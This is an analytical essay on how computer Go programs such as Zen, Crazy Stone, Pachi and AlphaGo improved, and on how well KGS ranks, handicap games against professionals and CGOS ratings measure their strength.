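Like MoGo, Pachi uses RAVE to share information across its tree, and by default it omits the UCT bonus. It adds a statistic called criticality, which measures how strongly owning a point correlates with winning the game. Favouring critical points gained about 69 Elo with few playouts but only about 10 with many. Spending more time on unclear positions gained up to 80 Elo. The rest of the gain came from adjusting more than 80 parameters, and at most one experiment in ten helped.

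Some of the software gains came from making extra cores usable. In *Go questions*, Shawul reproduces Coulom's measurements for Crazy Stone on eight cores. When each core had to lock the entire tree before updating it, the program ran 59,000 playouts a second, 2.6 times its single-core speed. After Coulom removed the lock, it ran 146,000 a second on the same eight cores, 6.5 times its single-core speed.

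### AlphaGo and the trend

DeepMind's AlphaGo raised the same question on a larger scale. In January 2016, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 even games against a field that included Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi. Giving four stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. By the KGS formula, those results put it about 4.9 stones above Crazy Stone and 5.4 above Zen. yoyoma guessed that the two programs were playing at about 5 dan in these tests, which would put AlphaGo at around 10 dan on a scale that stops at 9. The KGS record for programs at the time of the tests was 6 dan, about four stones lower.

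Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that published Grace's report, said this broke from the trend by at least a decade. In February 2016 Brundage replied that a fair comparison has to adjust for hardware, data and the size of the team.

The ratings in DeepMind's AlphaGo paper allow a partial adjustment for hardware. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 Elo on one machine with 48 processors and eight graphics processors, the chips that ran its neural networks. On the same scale, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Zen 1,888. On a cluster with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors, AlphaGo reached 3,168, a gain of 278 Elo, or little more than a stone, from 35 times as many graphics processors. The cluster therefore explains little of AlphaGo's lead over the other two programs, and the handicap results above came from the single machine.

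Reducing the number of graphics processors made a much larger difference. With only one, AlphaGo's rating was 2,181, about 250 Elo or 1.1 stones above Crazy Stone. This supports Brundage, because most of the break disappears on modest hardware. But AlphaGo's ratings came from games between its own versions, which exaggerate the effect of hardware, so its true lead with one graphics processor was probably larger.

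Neural networks may also have helped programs gain more from better hardware. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos tested a later Crazy Stone that used them, and it gained 147 Elo on a PC when given twice the time per move. The match was only 80 games of self-play, so the figure is uncertain and probably too high.

The day after the AlphaGo results appeared in yoyoma's thread, a participant there guessed that AlphaGo had ten times the computing power of Zen on KGS, and that this was worth a stone or two. Subtracting that leaves two or three of the four stones. That is two or three years of progress at one stone a year, or eight to twelve at the 0.26 ranks a year that programs gained after March 2012. Yudkowsky's decade is therefore plausible only if the slower rate is taken as the trend, and the choice of trend affects the estimate more than the hardware adjustment does.

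The effects of data and team size are harder to estimate in stones. AlphaGo's move-predicting network learned from about 30 million positions in KGS games, which other programmers could also have used. DeepMind's paper has twenty authors, whereas Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs. Zen and Crazy Stone were essentially one-person projects, and with a team of twenty they might have gained their next few stones sooner without any new idea.

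## How well a KGS rank measures a program's strength

### Fast and slow games

In August 2010, Zen19 played fast games and was ranked halfway between 3 and 4 dan, about two and a half ranks above Zen19N, the same program playing slow games. Zen19N's games gave each side 30 minutes, then five overtime periods of 30 seconds. The forum user yoyoma pointed to Zen19N when another user suspected that programs won only because fast games rushed their opponents.

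Longer time limits help people more than they help programs. At 10 seconds a move, a player who makes 120 moves has 20 minutes in all, not much less than in a game with 30 minutes per player. But a person with 30 minutes for the whole game can play the obvious moves at once and spend five minutes on the fight that decides it. A program gains less because, after enough playouts, further ones improve its estimates only slowly.

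Two Many Faces of Go accounts allow a cleaner comparison because they ran on the same hardware. According to a participant in yoyoma's 2010 thread, the account that played at 10 seconds a move was a strong 1 dan, and the one with 30 minutes for the whole game a weaker 1 dan. Ingo Althöfer, another participant, put the difference at perhaps half a rank.

The gap between Zen's ranks in fast and slow games narrowed over the next two years. In June 2011 yoyoma wrote in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that programs typically lost about one stone at slow settings, and Zen19D's account page gave an estimate of 5 dan for fast games and 4 dan for longer ones. By March 2012 Zen19D was 6 dan and Zen19N was 5 dan. Zen19N also ran on slower hardware, so the time settings probably explain only part of that difference.

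One participant in yoyoma's 2012 thread denied that Zen had reached 6 dan, arguing that 15-second overtime periods are ideal for a computer. Another agreed that slower accounts were the better measure but noted that the fast and slow accounts rose together. The slow account gained more ranks than the fast ones between 2010 and 2012, so fast games can't explain the climb. Fast games do affect the level, however, so it is reasonable to estimate Zen's strength in a club or tournament game at about one rank below Zen19D's KGS rank.

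### Opponents who study the program

Some people who watched the programs play did not believe their ranks. One forum user saw Many Faces of Go, then ranked 1 dan, repeatedly play out ladders that were already lost. A ladder is a simple chase across the board whose outcome even a weak player can foresee. Another user, topazg, rejected Zen's 3 dan rank outright and thought its strength against people was much more likely to be 1 kyu or 1 dan.

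Althöfer replied that a Monte Carlo program chooses moves only by its estimated chance of winning. When that estimate is 40% or less, the program often starts to play desperate moves, because it treats a loss by half a point the same as a loss by a hundred. Another participant said that a program should be ranked by its results, so one that wins half of many games against 1 dans is a 1 dan. That is a good answer to complaints about ugly moves, but it doesn't show how the program would do against someone who had studied it.

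John Fairbairn, who had worked on a program for shogi (Japanese chess), expected the ratings of MoGo and Zen to fall once people could buy the programs and learn how to beat them. His first chess computer gave him good games until he discovered its quirks, after which he won every time. In Go terms, he wrote, it had dropped from 1 dan to 6 kyu.

Older Go programs were extremely vulnerable to opponents who had studied their weaknesses. Nick Wedd's list of games between people and programs at computer-go.info shows that Handtalk beat two of three trainee professionals who gave it 13 stones in 1995. If they were about 6 dan, a 5 kyu should have been able to give Handtalk about three stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, then 5 kyu and later one of Pachi's programmers, gave it at least 17 and won. He had played many games to find its weaknesses, although his commercial copy may also have been weaker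 than the tournament version. Wedd considers Monte Carlo programs harder to exploit this way because their play is partly random, so an opponent can't count on them to repeat a blunder.

People had little chance to learn how to beat a particular program on KGS. Zen rarely met the same opponent there more than twice, according to Wedd's page at computer-go.info about a bet that the page's more determined player made against programs. In 1997 John Tromp, a Dutch 1 kyu, bet Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. They settled the bet in London in December 2010 with a match of up to seven games, when Tromp was a strong European 2 dan. Each side had 90 minutes, then had to play 20 moves in every five minutes. Zen's author declined to take part, so Cook used Many Faces of Go.

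Tromp won 4–0. The program's KGS account was 2 dan at the time, but a participant in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) estimated that the account had about six times the computing power Cook used in the first two games, and that the match version was little more than 1 dan. Cook rented a faster machine for the third game but lost that too. By the KGS formula, a 1 dan loses four straight games to a 2 dan 38% of the time, and another 2 dan does so 6% of the time. This makes the result weak evidence against a 1 dan rank and somewhat better evidence against 2 dan. Tromp felt that the games had been closer than the score, according to the International Go Federation's *Flying Finn wins London Open*. He would not repeat the bet, because he expected to lose within a couple of years.

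Thirteen months later, in January 2012, Tromp played Zen in a best-of-five match on KGS, again with 90 minutes a side, and lost 3–1. Zen used the account Zen19N, which was 4 dan at slow settings, and ran on a single 12-core PC. *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (hyperpape, 2012) reported that Zen's author apparently expected this version to be half a stone to a stone weaker than the usual one.

| Zen's true strength relative to Tromp | Chance that Zen wins 3–1 |
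|---|---|
| Equal | 19% |
| One rank stronger | 31% |
| Two ranks stronger | 17% |

The score best fits a program about one rank stronger than Tromp, but it hardly rules out the alternatives. Tromp is a strong European 2 dan, so this estimate is close to what Zen's 4 dan rank would predict after subtracting the hardware penalty.

Experience with Zen did not seem to help Tromp. He won the first game after Zen lost a large lead, then lost three in a row. A British 4 dan in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* thought that Tromp had tried to copy Zen's loose fighting in the centre and played worse as a result. Tromp may also have been tired, since he started each game at eight in the evening and played the last one on a Monday.

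A four-game result can also overstate a program's strength. On 31 December 2009, a version of Zen running on a 16-core cluster played four slow, even games against "mosa", an established KGS 5 dan, and won one. Taken alone, that result would put Zen at about 4 dan, eight months before Zen19 held a 3 dan rank in fast games.

### The evidence for 7 dan

When Zen19X reached 7 dan in January 2016, the British player doubted the rank for another reason. The account had mostly given moderate handicaps to low-dan players and had played only one even game against a 7 dan, which it won. Few 7 dans play on KGS, and the many weaker players tend to take the open games first.

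Handicap games are a poor substitute for even games at this level. In Mori's data, White won more than half of the games at large handicaps, so the formula probably overrates a player who mostly gives several stones. Games against weaker players also do not show whether a program can compete with opponents who make few mistakes.

Two days later the same player found the rank more believable. Zen19X had just beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans, one of whom was Pavol Lisý, a European professional. Someone objected that Zen had not had to give komi, but no komi is the normal KGS handicap when a 7 dan plays an 8 dan, so a win on those terms still supports 7 dan. The post lists only victories, so a win rate can't be calculated from it.

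### Movements in the KGS scale

A KGS rank also depends on where the server sets its scale. Wedd describes KGS players as slightly weaker than European players of the same rank, close to American ones and rather stronger than Japanese ones.

In May 2012, eight weeks after Zen19D reached 6 dan, wms explained in *KGS ranking revisited* (2012) that the whole KGS scale had shifted and that the staff were correcting it. For some months they had neglected the anchors, the players who fix the scale's overall level, and some anchors had not been playing reliably. Users reported sudden drops in rank, including one who lost ground on a day without playing and needed five straight wins to regain it. Another had felt that ranks were creeping upwards before the correction.

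Zen19D may therefore have reached 6 dan on a slightly generous scale. wms did not say how large the shift was. Zen19D's 62% win rate puts it about 0.4 of a rank above an average 6 dan, so a correction of up to half a rank would probably have left it at 6 dan.

Asked why KGS did not fix its strongest player at 9 dan, wms answered in *KGS ranking revisited* that everyone's rank would then move whenever that player improved, and would jump by two stones if the player left and the next best was two stones weaker. Using many anchors makes such jumps smaller. The remaining adjustments affect only comparisons between dates, but any claim about how many stones programs gained per year depends on those comparisons.

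An earlier shift was much larger. In *Historic changes in KGS ranks* (2016), a player recalled going from 7 kyu to 4 kyu overnight in late September 2006. Grace's charts of tournament entrants cover 2005 to 2008, which includes that date. If programs moved as far as this player did, the adjustment alone would have raised their ranks by three stones, as much as three years of progress at one stone a year.

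The same player thought that low dan ranks had become slightly harder to reach since about 2011 and that high dan ranks had become harder too. A change in who plays on a server can have this effect. A participant in *KGS rating drift (poll)* (2015) recalled that professionals on another server, IGS, once had to start at 4 dan if they wanted to stay anonymous, which pushed down the ratings of everyone below them. If KGS ranks did get harder to reach, the programs improved more between 2012 and 2016 than their ranks indicate. The evidence is one player's impression, based partly on strong players who may have been out of practice.

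An account's rank can change even while it is idle, because it depends on the current ranks of its past opponents. Zen19S's rank graph showed 5 dan in January 2012, but yoyoma explained in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* that this was due to such drift. The account had not played since September 2011, when it was a strong 4 dan. Its promotion therefore doesn't measure how long a slow account took to catch up with a fast one, and the forecast of 7 dan by September 2012 had little basis.

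### Matches against professionals and strong amateurs

Public matches provide a check from outside the KGS rating system. The opponents were serious, the time limits were usually longer, and the professionals' strength did not depend on KGS. To put the results on one scale, Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a 9p as a 9 dan amateur and a 1p as 6⅓ dan, and it counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ stones.

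A program that beats a 9p with a four-stone handicap has performed at 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan or better. One that loses to a 9p with a three-stone handicap has performed below 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 dan. A single game is weak evidence, so Wedd allows a margin of one stone. The win therefore makes a strength below 4.5 dan somewhat unlikely, and the loss makes a strength above 7.5 dan somewhat unlikely.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result for the program | Performance |
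|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 5 stones | Won by 11 points | Above 4.5 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 4 stones | Won by 20 points | Above 5.5 dan |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida 9p | 4 stones | Won by 2.5 points | Above 5.5 dan |
| March 2013 | Zen | Yoshio Ishida 9p | 4 stones | Lost | Below 5.5 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda 9p | 4 stones | Won by 2.5 points | Above 5.5 dan |
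| March 2014 | Zen | Norimoto Yoda 9p | 4 stones | Lost | Below 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun 9p | 4 stones | Won | Above 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun 9p | 3 stones | Lost | Below 6.5 dan |

These results fit a strength of around 5.5 dan, between the 5 dan that Zen held at slow settings in March 2012 and the 6 dan it held in fast games. At least one of the losses was close. According to the blog *computer go adventures*, Zen was a few points ahead of Yoda in their 2014 game before it made several endgame mistakes. It resigned when it was about 1.5 points behind.

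The games against Takemiya allow the most direct comparison, because Zen used the same hardware as Zen19S and Zen19D. But the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) noted that Zen had won partly by avoiding fights and judging the whole board well. With fewer handicap stones, it would have to take more risks. Wedd's conversion assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level, which may not hold for a program that plays safely when it is ahead.

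The conversion also relies on equal steps between professional grades, and it treats grades from different national systems and servers as equivalent. Two games from one 2015 event show how rough the conversion can be. Zen took four stones in both. It beat a 5p, a performance above 4.2 dan, and lost to a 1p, a performance below 2.8 dan.

Wedd's list clearly attributes 13 four-stone games against professionals to Zen from March 2012 to the end of 2015. Zen won five of the six games in 2012 and only one of the seven after that. If the six wins had been spread at random over the 13 games, the chance of at least five falling in 2012 would have been about 2.5%. Changes in Zen's hardware and opponents may explain the drop, but professionals may also have learned how to play against it. Chun-Hsun Chou 9p, who had faced programs regularly since at least 2009, lost to Zen at four stones in 2012 and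 beat it at four stones in 2015. Fairbairn's prediction may have been partly right for opponents who kept playing programs, even though Zen's KGS rank did not fall.

Games without a handicap against strong amateurs avoid the handicap conversion. In October 2014 Crazy Stone played Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, in a best-of-five match on KGS with an hour a side. *Human-Computer Go challenge, starting this Saturday* (maproom, 2014) listed both players as 6 dan. Dickhut won 3–1. If the two had been equally strong, Crazy Stone would still have had a 31% chance of losing by that score or worse. Under the KGS formula, one win in four games implies that the program was about 0.84 of a rank weaker than its opponent.

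Dickhut's European rating was 2,537, about 300 points (three ranks) above Tromp's 2,231. If Tromp was a strong 2 dan, Dickhut was closer to a strong 5 dan than to a 6 dan, and Crazy Stone performed at between 4 and 5 dan on the European scale, or a little higher on the KGS scale.

In 2015 Zen lost to Dickhut by the same score and lost both its games to Rita Pocsai, a 5 dan, but won two of three even games against Wen-Chih Chen, a 6 dan. Together, these matches suggest the best programs of 2012 to 2015 were about 5 dan against serious opponents with plenty of time, roughly one rank below their best on KGS.

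Two wins against professionals soon afterwards gave some support to Zen19X's 7 dan rank. In February 2016, Zen used the same kind of server and beat Atsushi Ida 8p with four stones, which indicates only a performance above 5.2 dan. In March it beat Koichi Kobayashi 9p by 4.5 points with three stones, which indicates a performance above 6.5 dan. Neither Zen nor Crazy Stone had performed that well against a 9p in the earlier matches in the table.

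### Ratings from games between programs

CGOS, the server for games between programs, avoids some of the problems with KGS. Its results don't depend on whether a human opponent is distracted or short of time, and GNU Go's fixed rating of 1,800 anchors the scale. Coulom's doubt about whether gains against other programs carry over to games against people still applies.

Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) plots the highest ratings on CGOS over time. After Monte Carlo methods arrived in 2006, the top rating rose slowly until 2012. In 2016, when programs adopted deep learning, it jumped on the 19×19 board but not on 9×9. The earlier rise was slow relative to that jump, so the graph is consistent with the steady improvement in KGS ranks before 2012, but it does not confirm a rate of one stone a year.

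The graph can't confirm the slowdown either, because CGOS stopped running from 2012 to 2015, almost exactly the years in which no program on KGS rose above 6 dan. When the server returned, it gave each program 15 minutes a game on the large board instead of 20, so ratings from before and after the gap are not strictly comparable.
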